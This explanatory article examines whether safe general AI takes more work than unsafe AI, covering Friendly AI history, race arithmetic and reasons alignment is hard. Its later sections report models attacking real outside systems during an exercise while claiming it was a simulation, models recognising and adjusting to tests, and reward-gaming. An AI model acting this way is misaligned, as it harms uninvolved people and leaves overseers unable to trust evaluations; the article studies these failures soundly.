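# Is Safe General AI Harder to Build Than Any General AI? The Argument, the Race and the Ways Out

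## What friendly, general and narrow AI mean

Friendly AI is a general artificial intelligence whose goals are reliably good for humanity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American AI researcher and writer, coined the term around 2000, and most researchers now speak of AI alignment instead. A friendly AI has to do everything that any general AI does and also have reliably good goals, so a developer who ignores that extra requirement may finish first. Researchers have argued for 25 years over how much work the requirement adds, whether developers who skip it would really win a race, and what anyone could do if they would.

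### Narrow, general and superintelligent

Narrow AI is strong in one domain and weak or useless outside it. For example, Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, could not play draughts. A program that designs proteins or breaks codes is also narrow. "Narrow" describes only a system's breadth, so a narrow system can still be very powerful and very dangerous.

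General AI, or AGI (artificial general intelligence), can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, across domains and without anyone having to rebuild it for each one. The concept is modeled on the human mind. *Why AI Safety?*, an introduction from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, calls human intelligence general because people never had to evolve separate modules for theoretical physics, software engineering and heart surgery. A single general AI could check a physicist's derivation, repair a payroll program and plan a surgical operation.

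Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. No such system exists, but one might outdo every laboratory at discovery, every company at manufacturing and every diplomat at persuasion. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, compared the position of people facing such a system to that of chimpanzees, who cannot negotiate with humans. They also gave two reasons why it might arrive suddenly. If the software for general AI comes late, there will by then be enough cheap computing power to run a great many copies at high speed. And an AI as good as people at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version could do the same.

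### Aligned and Friendly

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend or, in a stronger sense, what is good for people. It can go wrong even when the developers mean well. Yudkowsky (2008), in a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, discussed Bill Hibbard's proposal to train a machine to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and then to make that happiness the goal of more intelligent machines. During development, the only way for the AI to produce what it classes as a smiling face is to please somebody. A vastly more capable AI might find that tiny molecular pictures of smiles satisfy the same test, and fill the galaxy with them. (Hibbard disputed part of this criticism, and had by then replaced the proposal with a more elaborate one.)

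Friendly AI is the strong form of alignment. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues defined it in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010) as AI with benevolent motivations that stay stable while the system improves itself. They give the example of Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want anyone killed. An AI with good goals should likewise decline to rewrite them, provided it can foresee the effects of its changes to itself. They hoped to guarantee the AI's aims rather than its results. Nobody can tell by inspecting Deep Blue that it will beat Kasparov, but an inspection might show that it searches for winning positions.

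They also held that builders have to pick, from an enormous range of possible minds, one that already prefers to be Friendly, rather than add a conscience to a finished machine. Calling Friendliness "one more requirement" is slightly misleading, since it may affect the whole design.

### Three things that "safe" can mean

How much work safety adds depends on what kind of safety is required. Suppose a city lets an AI control its traffic lights. The least demanding requirement is that the AI do this one limited task safely: cut delays, cause no crashes, leave everything else alone and switch off on command. It is harder to build an AI that does what its operators intend, whatever they ask for next. If the transport department orders it to bring accidents down to zero, it has to understand that the department does not want every road closed. It would serve a corrupt department just as faithfully.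 An AI that acts on human values without supervision is the hardest to build, because it has to work out for itself what purposes the roads and everything else should serve.

The difficulty rises from one kind of AI to the next because each has fewer safeguards. Engineers building an AI for a single limited task can list many of the ways it could fail and check the result. An AI that follows its operators' intentions has to interpret them correctly across every kind of work, but the operators can still correct it. Once supervision ends, a mistake about values goes uncorrected. Even copying present values faithfully could be such a mistake. Yudkowsky and colleagues remarked that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to restore slavery.

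Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) proposed to get round this by having the AI aim at what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Friendly artificial intelligence*). A first AI would study human nature and then produce the AI that humanity would ask for on reflection. Nobody has made the idea precise enough to program.

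An AI given a limited task is not necessarily a narrow AI. "Narrow" describes what a system can do, and builders may ask a very capable general AI to do one large thing and stop. MIRI's own thinking moved in that direction. In the discussion under *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI* (2025), Wei Dai, a longtime critic of MIRI's plans, distinguishes an early plan for a "sovereign" Friendly AI, which would act on its own judgement, from a later plan for a "Task AI". The stock example of a task is to "burn all the GPUs", the chips on which AI runs. Another participant replied that a task of that size depends on many of the same things as a safe takeover of the world would. So the order of difficulty holds only for jobs of similar size, and disarming every AI developer on Earth is a much bigger and harder job than controlling traffic lights.

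### Where the question came from

Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, its stated mission was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The institute changed its name to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. MIRI now says its original goal was to speed up progress towards smarter-than-human AI.

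The founders were openly in a hurry to build general AI. *Is rushing friendly AI our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a satirical forum post, reproduces much of the institute's web page from October 2000, on which the institute said it "seriously intends to build a true general intelligence". It expected its AI to pass the human level between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. The founders said that an AI of their own design would be friendly to humanity. Their hurry came partly from fear of nanotechnology. In 1999 Yudkowsky had given humanity at most a 30% chance of survival, with a war of self-replicating nanomachines possible from 2003, and saw a transhuman AI as the way out.

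The first long treatment of the problem, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), followed in June 2001. It applied the term to any AI advanced enough to make real-world plans, and defined it by outward behaviour that benefits people and does not harm them. Yudkowsky thought Friendliness would take little extra work, which may surprise readers of his later writing. He estimated that even an all-out project would spend at most a tenth as many programmer-hours on Friendliness as on the rest of the AI. A rival who skipped it would therefore gain little, and differences in funding or talent would matter more.

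Yudkowsky made one exception to this rule, for developers with a great excess of computing power. More computing power lets people build AI with less understanding, but it does not obviously help them make it Friendly. With enough of it, they could breed an AI by trial and selection instead of designing it. Friendliness would then take up most of the programmers' effort, and a project that "cheated" on it would finish ahead of the others. In that case, he thought humanity might survive competition among ten leading projects, but not among a hundred. Today's developers are much closer to the exception than to the rule, since they train their models with enormous computing power instead of designing them piece by piece. This does not establish whether safety takes up most of their work.

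In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) recalled losing confidence in his own plans late in 2002. He looked back at his 1997 proposals and saw that they would have ended in disaster if anyone had managed to carry them out. He decided that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready". He knew the usual reply, that careless rivals will overtake anyone who delays for safety, and had once made it himself. He thought that researchers can easily picture a competitor beating them but find it much harder to picture making a fatal mistake themselves.

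In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, replied to him that he thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so anyone who insisted on solving it beforehand was unlikely to be first. He added that a theory of Friendliness without a concrete AI design would probably miss important things. Another reader replied that there is no point in arriving sooner at a bad outcome, and the problem is hard because both of them were right.

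In the 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky made the case to readers outside this circle. He argued that better hardware lets people build AI with less and less understanding, but doesn't help them make it Friendly. His nightmare was a world that had all the mature, powerful techniques needed for a non-Friendly AI, where building a Friendly one would mean redoing thirty years of research from scratch. He named neural networks, the basis of nearly all current AI, among the techniques too opaque for building Friendly AI. Because he expected a sudden jump in ability, he concluded that the first AI to make that jump had to be Friendly.

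For years the institute meant to build that first AI itself. In a video from 2011 or earlier, quoted in the discussion of Dai's post, Yudkowsky said, "Someone has to do it. 'Someone' is us." By 2013 the institute had softened this plan. MIRI's *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013), by its then director Luke Muehlhauser, describes a compromise over the bylaws, under which the institute would build such an AI only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped it would never be necessary, and noted that few people thought a nonprofit had much chance of being first anyway. Today MIRI calls for all AI development to stop until someone has solved alignment.

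### The chain of argument, and where AI stands

The argument that grew out of this history starts from the claim that safe general AI is harder to build than general AI, because it has to meet a further requirement. It adds that competition rewards developers who skip that requirement. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned of an arms race that the competitor most willing to trade safety for speed might win, and Muehlhauser and Bostrom expected governments to face the same pressure. Dangerous narrow systems may be easier to build than either kind of general AI, and so may come first. If all of this holds, developers can cooperate on a slower pace, or somebody can prevent the dangerous projects, perhaps with what the AI researcher Ben Goertzel calls an AI Nanny, a system of limited power that watches for such projects and stops them. A reader can accept some of these claims without accepting the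 others.

For a long time nobody could test any of them. According to Wikipedia, in 2014 the roboticist Alan Winfield compared the difficulty of building human-level AI to that of travelling faster than light. As of December 2026, that comparison looks poor. General-purpose models work as agents. A person sets a goal, and the model plans the steps, uses software tools and checks its own results. These agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. They write most of the code at the leading AI companies and do a growing share of the research there. Whether they already count as general AI depends on how strictly one reads "most intellectual work".

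They also arrived by roughly the route that safety researchers had feared. In *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), published by the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, one speaker guessed that the fastest way to AGI was "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", very unlike what one would build with safety in mind from the start. Developers did get here through machine learning, and they now have to make the systems it produces safe.

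This makes the old question practical. Developers can now measure how much safety work adds to staff time and computing bills on real systems, and how much it reduces performance. Their rivals are identifiable companies with budgets. The gap in difficulty between building safe and unsafe AI may also soon change, because AI does a growing share of both capabilities and alignment research. The careless developer's advantage grows if models speed up capabilities research more than alignment research, and it could shrink if they speed up alignment research as much or more.

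## The argument that safe general AI takes more work than general AI

The careless developer's advantage rests on an argument short enough to write out in full. Every friendly general AI is also a general AI. The cheapest friendly design, whatever it turns out to be, is therefore already on the list of all general AI designs, and the cheapest design on the whole list must cost the same or less. In symbols, let G be all the general AIs that people could build, F the friendly ones among them, and c(x) the cost of building x. Then:

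min c(x) for x in F ≥ min c(x) for x in G

Accepting this argument requires no knowledge of AI. For the same reason, the cheapest house with a fireproof roof cannot cost less than the cheapest house of any kind. But the argument proves only that friendly AI is *at least as hard* to build as general AI. The two would take the same amount of work if the easiest general AI to build happened to be friendly.

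Getting from "at least as hard" to "harder" takes two more premises. The easiest route to general AI must fail to produce a friendly one by itself, and adding whatever is missing must take substantial time. Without the second premise, safe general AI might take only a week longer to build, a gap that hardly any rival could exploit.

*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) gives the version of the argument that most people have in mind. To build an aligned superintelligence, a team has to solve both the problem of building AI and the problem of aligning it, while a team that builds a harmful one can ignore alignment. This resembles the subset argument but also assumes that the two problems are separate, so that the work on one adds to the work on the other. The problems may instead overlap, or progress on one may help with the other.

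The inequality also compares the best possible routes rather than actual teams, so a brilliant careful team can still beat a mediocre careless one. To isolate the effect of caution, Yudkowsky (2017), in *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, imagined two projects with the same ideas about capabilities and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut and produces an unaligned superintelligence. The other hurries where it can but takes enough care to keep its chance of success above 25%. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50% longer or two years longer, whichever is less. If the reckless project would take two years, the careful one would take at least three, and if the reckless one would take ten, the careful one would take at least twelve.

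### Whether the cheapest route misses friendliness

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky wrote that building a Friendly AI requires a goal that stays fixed while the system rewrites itself, something good for it to do and, hardest of all, a framework for such goals that does not wipe everyone out. He contrasted this with "the easier problem of wiping out the human species", which he wrote only requires a team to try things until a few work and then tack them together.

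Researchers could build an unsafe general AI without any ill will. Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his *Global Catastrophic Risks* chapter, pictured researchers who pile up working algorithms without understanding how the combination works. They expect the result to be friendly, with no better reason than some early researchers had for expecting neural networks to be intelligent. He thought both groups were closer to alchemists than to civil engineers. Ignorance worried him less if the researchers knew they were ignorant.

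These points show that a bad result is possible, but give little indication of how likely it is. McAleese tries to show that it is likely by pointing out that good goals are a tiny fraction of all possible goals, so an AI with a random goal would almost certainly be harmful. That is true, but nobody chooses goals at random. English sentences are a tiny fraction of all possible strings of letters, yet children produce them all day. The likelihood of a bad result depends on which goals the easiest methods produce, and developers of today's models start by training them to predict human writing, which is hardly a random way to choose goals.

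McAleese also offers the hydrogen bomb as a precedent. Engineers built it in the 1950s, and 70 years later nobody had worked out how to generate electricity from controlled fusion. With nuclear fission, however, control came first. Enrico Fermi's team ran a controlled chain reaction in Chicago in December 1942, two and a half years before the first atomic bomb, and the bomb program needed reactors to make plutonium.

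Some people at the Singularity Institute reportedly hoped for something like the fission case, expecting the institute's design to be both safer and quicker to implement than its rivals'. Someone could believe this if they doubted that projects working from heuristics, without a deep theory of intelligence, would ever produce much. If general AI required that understanding, careless builders couldn't save time by skipping it. Machine learning has since given them a way to proceed without it, so that hope seems to have failed.

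Surprisingly little has been added to the claim since it was first made. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) states that developing general AI without regard for its safety is "faster and easier" than developing it safely, and cites McAleese. It then builds a case about American and Chinese policy on that claim. Its conclusion may well be right, but the support for this step is one paragraph and the comparison with fusion.

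### Effort, time, reliability and checking

"Harder" can mean taking more effort, measured in total working hours and computing power, or taking more calendar time, so that the finished system arrives later. Five hundred extra engineers who work alongside everybody else add a lot of effort but may cause no delay, while a six-month trial that ten people supervise takes little effort and delays the release by six months. Calendar time is what matters in a race. Yudkowsky's low estimate of 2001 was in programmer-hours, a measure of effort, and his 2017 claim was about time. The two do not strictly conflict, though he had clearly become more pessimistic in between.

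To back the later claim, Yudkowsky pointed to other fields where strict demands slow people down. NASA has written almost bug-free code for some projects, at 100 times the usual cost per line. Surgeons probably need at least 50% longer to operate on people than they would need for equally complex work on large plants if killing a tenth of the plants were acceptable. These comparisons make some delay believable, but they don't establish how long it would be for AI, and a cost per line of code doesn't convert neatly into months.

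Reliability is the chance that the finished system is safe. A team can finish sooner by accepting lower reliability, so an estimate of the delay is meaningless without a required level of reliability. Yudkowsky's threshold of 25% is very low, since a project with a 70% chance of failure would still count as careful. A project aiming for 99% reliability would presumably need much more than his extra 50% of time.

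Developers also have to check that an AI is friendly, and its goals are harder to see than whether it has written a program that runs. Rendall and colleagues note that many different goals can produce the same behavior in training. The most advanced systems can also often tell when someone is testing them, and sometimes adjust their behavior. Civil engineers have an easier time because they choose what to build. They need only one design that they can say will carry 30-ton vehicles, and don't have to predict whether an arbitrary heap of steel would. An AI developer who likewise built only designs that people could check would have to reject some that would have turned out friendly. The subset argument therefore applies a second time. AIs that people can show to be friendly are a subset of friendly AIs, so the easiest of them to build takes at least as much work as the easiest friendly AI.

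### What a delay does to a race

Suppose capability work needs C months and alignment work needs A months. If both can run in parallel, the safe system takes max(C, A) months. If alignment work has to wait until the design is finished, the safe system takes C + A months. D is the extra delay compared with a team that does no alignment work.

Take C = 36 and A = 24. Side by side, everything is ready after 36 months, and D is zero. One after the other, it takes 60 months, and D is 24. Most real projects would fall somewhere in between. If three quarters of the alignment work can go on early and the last quarter has to wait for the finished system, the early part takes 18 months and fits easily inside the 36. Only the remaining 6 months cause a delay. The same 24 months of work can therefore cost anything from nothing to two years, depending on how much of it has to wait. (This also assumes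 that the alignment staff would not otherwise have sped up the capability work.)

Given this timing, an obvious policy is to do as much alignment work as possible early. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommended this in *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) and called it "differential intellectual progress". They wanted AI safety to progress faster than AI capability, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe.

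Nate Soares of MIRI expected much of the work to come late. His July 2017 *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead* imagines a group that more or less understands how to build general AI. If it were reckless, it could have its system improving itself within a year. The group wants to add an alarm that goes off when the system thinks in forbidden ways. But it finds that the "thoughts" arise from interactions among many scattered parts, or that the system's internal language changes faster than the monitoring tools can follow, so it has to rebuild large parts of the system. Soares gave more than a dozen such stories, and several of the repairs take many months. He later warned that the list should not be taken as representative, because he thought the real trouble would start earlier and be more basic. According to the introduction to the list, a safety-conscious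 group needs a lead of more than a year when it reaches general AI.

Let L be the number of months by which the careful team is ahead in capability, negative if it is behind. The team finishes first only if L is greater than the delay, D.

For example, suppose there are two teams, and the careful one's lead before any safety delay is equally likely to be anything from −12 to +12 months. If safety work delays it by D months, it finishes first only if its lead is greater than D, which has a probability of (12 − D)/24. That is 50% with no delay, 25% with a delay of 6 months, and zero with a delay of 12 months, which is Yudkowsky's estimate of the extra time a two-year project would need.

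How much a month costs depends on how close the race is:

| Extra delay D | Lead between −6 and +6 months | Lead between −12 and +12 months | Lead between −24 and +24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 months | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 3 months | 25% | 37.5% | 43.75% |
| 6 months | 0% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 12 months | 0% | 0% | 25% |

In a close race, even a modest safety program will make the team that runs it lose, while a team with a large enough lead has time for one. When there are more than two teams, what matters is the lead over the fastest careless rival, so each additional rival makes it harder for a careful team to win. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programs on general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns.

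A careful team that finishes first may still build an unsafe AI. Suppose, in the middle column, that three months of extra work make the system safe with a probability of 40%, and six months with a probability of 80%. The team's chance of finishing first with a safe AI is 37.5% × 40% = 15% with the shorter delay and 25% × 80% = 20% with the longer one, so the longer delay is better. If nine months raised the probability of safety to 90%, the team would finish first only 12.5% of the time, and the combined chance would drop to about 11%. In this model, a team can therefore take too much care, at least if its rival doesn't slow down too. The models of racing cover how rivals react to each other's choices.

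In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should race hard to build a healthy lead, so that it could "cash in" part of it on alignment work at the critical time. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would not start a preventive war before the United States could use its lead, and that Washington would care about safety once it was ahead. The arithmetic supports Aschenbrenner's plan only if L stays the same while the leader stops. Racing harder may also bring general AI forward for everyone and take people and money away from safety research, which would leave more of the alignment work for the end and make D grow along with L.

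### Whether the first to finish wins

In the model, whoever finishes first wins, an idea the economist Robin Hanson disputed. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects an argument the two had carried on in blog posts since late 2008. Hanson began by asking readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which develops tools that help it develop better tools, keeps them to itself, and plans to emerge suddenly one day and take over the world.

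Hanson thought that Douglas Engelbart had come close to trying the tool-building part. Engelbart saw in 1962 that computers could improve one another's usefulness in a rapid loop, and in 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. He never claimed that he would take over anything. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Hanson's explanation, in the post "Friendly Teams", is that good tools require thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and these usually build up across a large community of builders and users. If AI is like that, a team that gets there six months early gains some market share but doesn't take over the world.

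In "Friendliness Factors", published a day after "Friendly Teams", Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor pulls ahead of the rest. The gap widens when a design depends on a few crucial choices, or when the first winner can grab a prize and then defend it easily. It narrows when information leaks, standards are shared, or firms need one another's products. He believed that information had become much leakier over history, which "seems to bode well for our future".

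Yudkowsky accepted every factor on the list and added several, among them "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He thought that such factors, together with the help that earlier wins give in later rounds, explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. He also objected to the post's title, saying that a single mind far more powerful than all others would still be Friendly in his sense if it did not kill people or order them about.

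Hanson did not dispute that safety takes extra work, only that the resulting delay is fatal. Yudkowsky thought a careful team that finished second would usually be too late to matter, but Hanson thought it could still make a difference. Hanson did worry about project leaders who overestimate their control over their creations. He thought that if everybody agreed the problem was serious, most would take roughly the right amount of care, so the danger comes from the most overconfident few. He proposed finding a better way to form a shared and believable judgement of the risk, such as prediction markets.

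Engelbart is a single case, and nobody in 1968 could get the tools to improve themselves. Developers now partly do this, which is much closer to what Yudkowsky meant by recursivity. But leaks still happen, and some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

### Is there really an extra delay?

Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic and now runs it, doubted the whole framework. In a conversation that GiveWell (2011) recorded, he called the concepts of "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI so vague that they probably "just won't apply at all to what actually happens". Others in the conversation had compared the work to defusing a bomb, and he was not sure there was a bomb, or that it would look the way they imagined. The subset argument still holds for any definition of "friendly", but the delay depends on the definition, so any single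 estimate of it assumes a particular one. Building an AI that safely does one limited task might take a team racing its rivals very little extra time, while building one that acts on human values without supervision might take decades longer.

Shane Legg objected to Yudkowsky that a theory of Friendliness without a concrete AI design would miss important things. If Legg was right, much of the alignment work has to wait for a design, so the time it takes is added to the time spent on the design, and D is large. This worsens the careful team's position, but it is also a reason for the team to study real systems as early as it can. McAleese makes a milder version of the point, that alignment research becomes more useful as general AI approaches because researchers grow more confident that the systems they experiment on resemble the ones that will matter.

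Others took the opposite view, that people could work out Friendliness in full long before general AI became a threat, so that safe and unsafe projects would start from the same point. Even then, the safe projects would have the extra work of implementing it. Companies shipped web browsers that broke the public standards for displaying pages for years, because following the standards took work and rivals were not waiting. The stakes with AI are much higher, and a developer who really understood Friendliness would know that leaving it out was suicidal. That would restrain developers who were convinced of the danger, but not those who weren't, or a company that faithfully aligned its AI with its own shareholders and nobody else.

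A finished theory would also help because the careful group could give it to whoever was ahead instead of having to win the race itself. This would work as long as the leader listened and had a system the theory could apply to.

Alignment research may also improve capabilities, which would weaken the premise that the missing part takes extra time. McAleese expects more capable models to understand instructions better and to be more robust, both of which help with safety. Conversely, a technique that makes a model do what people ask also makes it more useful. But if an alignment technique speeds up development, a careless rival can adopt it and skip the rest of the safety work. The fastest route to any general AI then includes the technique, and by the subset argument the fastest route to a safe one is still no shorter. Useful alignment research can therefore reduce D to zero but not below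 it. A careful team can still gain a longer lead by keeping the technique secret.

A commercial objection is that customers won't pay for an AI that ignores its instructions, so even careless developers have to do a good part of the alignment work. This surely reduces their lead over careful developers to the work that safety requires but customers don't demand. Customers will notice an AI that pays the wrong staff, and they will complain until somebody fixes it. They are much less likely to notice one that behaves well because it can tell that someone is watching.

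## Why the extra work may be large

How far a careful team falls behind depends on how much alignment work there is and how much of it has to wait for a finished system. Researchers who expect a long delay give four main reasons: human values are hard to specify, good behavior in training may not carry over to new situations, a system may behave well in a test only to pass it, and the worst mistakes may appear only once the system is too strong for anyone to correct.

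Yudkowsky made the pessimistic case in 2022, in a long list of reasons to expect general AI to kill everyone. He would have settled for an AI that completes one superhuman feat of engineering with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought that alignment need not take long in itself, and that researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future with all the simple ideas that turn out to work.

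His comparison came from neural networks. For decades most of them used the sigmoid, a mathematical function that passes training signals poorly through many layers. Then researchers switched to the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. Anyone can use it after hearing of it once, but it took decades to catch on. In Yudkowsky's view, nearly all the extra work is discovery, which researchers have to do against a deadline. If he is right, the delay would be six months at most for a team with the textbook, but nobody can estimate it for a team without one.

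### Specifying what people value

People value many things, and a goal that leaves one of them out can go badly wrong. Suppose a care home puts an AI in charge of its residents and tells it to keep them healthy and alive for as long as possible. Visitors bring infections, so the AI ends the visits. Residents fall on the stairs, so it locks them in their rooms. Company and freedom carry small health risks and were not part of the goal, so a system that pursues the goal hard enough will sacrifice both entirely. A weaker system would do less damage because it would find fewer ways to trade them for health.

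How much an omission matters depends on how values combine. Suppose ten things matter equally, and the AI scores a perfect 1 on nine of them and 0 on the one its designers forgot. If the values add up, people get nine tenths of what they want, but if they multiply, so that each is worthless without the others, people get nothing. Real values are surely somewhere in between, but a resident who is healthy but locked in has much less than nine tenths of a good life. Even a complete list would not be enough, because the designers would also need to know how much of one value to give up for another, such as how much risk of infection a grandchild's visit is worth to a particular resident this week.

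Programmers don't have to write all of this down, though the extra work would be enormous and perhaps endless if they did. Developers train language models on a vast amount of human writing, which is full of people explaining what they care about and arguing over how to trade one thing against another. Anyone who describes the care home to a current model will get an explanation of what is wrong with the locked doors, and probably a suggestion about masks. Twenty years ago, teaching a machine what people care about looked like a large part of the problem, but it has mostly been a by-product of making models useful.

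Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, writing as evhub (2025) in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, worries about future models but gives one of the most favourable assessments of current language models, judging most of them "pretty well aligned". He compared what Claude 3 Opus, an older Anthropic model, and a median human would each want on full reflection, in the sense of Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He thought the choice between them was close and that he would probably pick Claude.

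But a model can know what people value without acting on it. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, rebuilt the test as a simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

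So learning from text has removed most of the work of describing human values, at least for everyday cases. Developers still have to make that knowledge control what a model does, and nothing in the AISI result suggests that they can do this without extra work.

### Carrying good behavior into new situations

Training rewards good behavior in the situations the trainers thought of. An assistant that handles complaints might be rewarded whenever a customer marks a complaint as settled. The goals "help the customer" and "get the complaint marked as settled" then lead to the same actions, until somebody gives the assistant permission to mark complaints itself. Nobody can tell from its training record which goal it learned.

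Yudkowsky thinks this is much worse for a very capable AI. Trainers cannot let such a system try to kill people and then mark it down for doing so. They have to do all the alignment training in safe conditions and hope that the results hold in dangerous ones. Skill carries over easily to new situations. A system that can drive red cars can also drive blue ones, because the same methods work for both. If good conduct carries over less well than skill, a system in a new situation will be fully capable but will not reliably behave well.

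One objection is that good conduct usually does carry over to situations the training didn't cover. People bring models many requests that no trainer foresaw, and most of the answers are fine. When one isn't, the developer can add similar cases to the next round of training, much as engineers improve other products by fixing faults as they find them.

Both sides can find support in the assessment that Anthropic published in September 2026, after its Claude models had broken into other organizations' computers in four incidents. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises from the same outside supplier. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve a secret piece of text from a fictional target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given it access. Throughout the most serious incident, Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. It uploaded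 a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model went on to enter a real security company's database.

Anthropic at first treated the incidents as closer to operational failures because it thought the models believed the targets were part of the exercise. To test this explanation, its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points partway through the incident and changed the evidence it saw. When they made it clearer that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its actions hardly changed. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The researchers also showed the same computer outputs, without the preceding work, to separate copies of the model, and these were much more likely to recognize a real system. Anthropic concluded that the model had been interpreting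 the evidence in whatever way let it continue with the task.

This fits the pessimists' argument quite well. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack. It appeared in exercises that involved 10 to 34 hours of active work per run and mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real world. Anthropic had never tested that combination, and its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe.

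Optimists can point out that Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as bad. However, a first scan for signs of internet access picked out only 9.2 million of them for closer review, which makes the result less reassuring. Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercise in which the only solution lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with roughly 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Adding more alignment exercises to the training reduced the biased reasoning, which may explain some of the improvement. The trend seems to have continued, since *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks.

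A drop from 80% to 30% between closely related models is fast and suggests that a good deal of alignment work is ordinary engineering. But 30% is still far too high for an action that might do serious harm. Anthropic also found no single root cause, so it can't be sure that it has fixed the underlying problem rather than just the examples. Nobody at Anthropic knew what to correct until a finished model had misbehaved. Alignment work like this has to wait for the system, which adds to a careful team's delay.

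We don't know whether the next correction will be as easy. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks opinions of the company depend on the answer. If the problems are hard but Anthropic's methods can solve them, the company mainly needs to apply those methods carefully, which he thinks it could learn to do. He writes that "things look rather grim for everyone" if the problems go well beyond those methods.

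### Telling good goals from good acting

A model with bad goals can pass a test of its goals if it recognizes the test and answers as a model with good goals would, whereas a model that can't program can't pass a programming test.

Passing a test is much weaker evidence of good goals if the model can recognize tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model has bad goals, and that a model with good goals always passes. If a model with bad goals would pass only one time in ten, a pass lowers the chance of bad goals to about 1%. If it would pass 95 times in a hundred, because it nearly always recognizes tests, a pass lowers the chance only to about 9.5%. More tests of the same kind hardly help, since a model that recognizes one will probably recognize the next.

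Current models often recognize tests. AISI examines new models before their release, and in one such test Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of runs whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026). A model can consider this and still behave as it normally would, so the figure doesn't show how often the model put on an act.

Anthropic has a stricter measure, which cheema (2026) examined in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity went through each transcript of Anthropic's audit, and a judge scored whether the model treated the situation as a test and let that affect a real choice. The score was high enough to count in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier Claude models. In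 the post, cheema criticizes Anthropic for giving hardly any estimate of how this changed the model's behavior, or even in which direction.

Awareness of a test can make a model look worse as well as better. Mythos 5 attacked real companies while writing that everything around it was simulated. A model might take more risks in a test than in real use, which would lead a developer to overestimate the danger. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators not to rely on this possibility, and to treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning describes the situation as simulated.

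Developers don't have to judge a model by its behavior alone, which is a good answer to the charge that they can't tell good goals from good acting. They can read the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, and can partly read its internal activity. They can also make their tests more realistic. Testers have built coding exercises that leading models of late 2025 could barely tell from real use. Tests that tempt a model to misbehave can also produce reassuring results. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, reported that Google's model did not sabotage the monitoring of its own behavior when testers gave it the chance.

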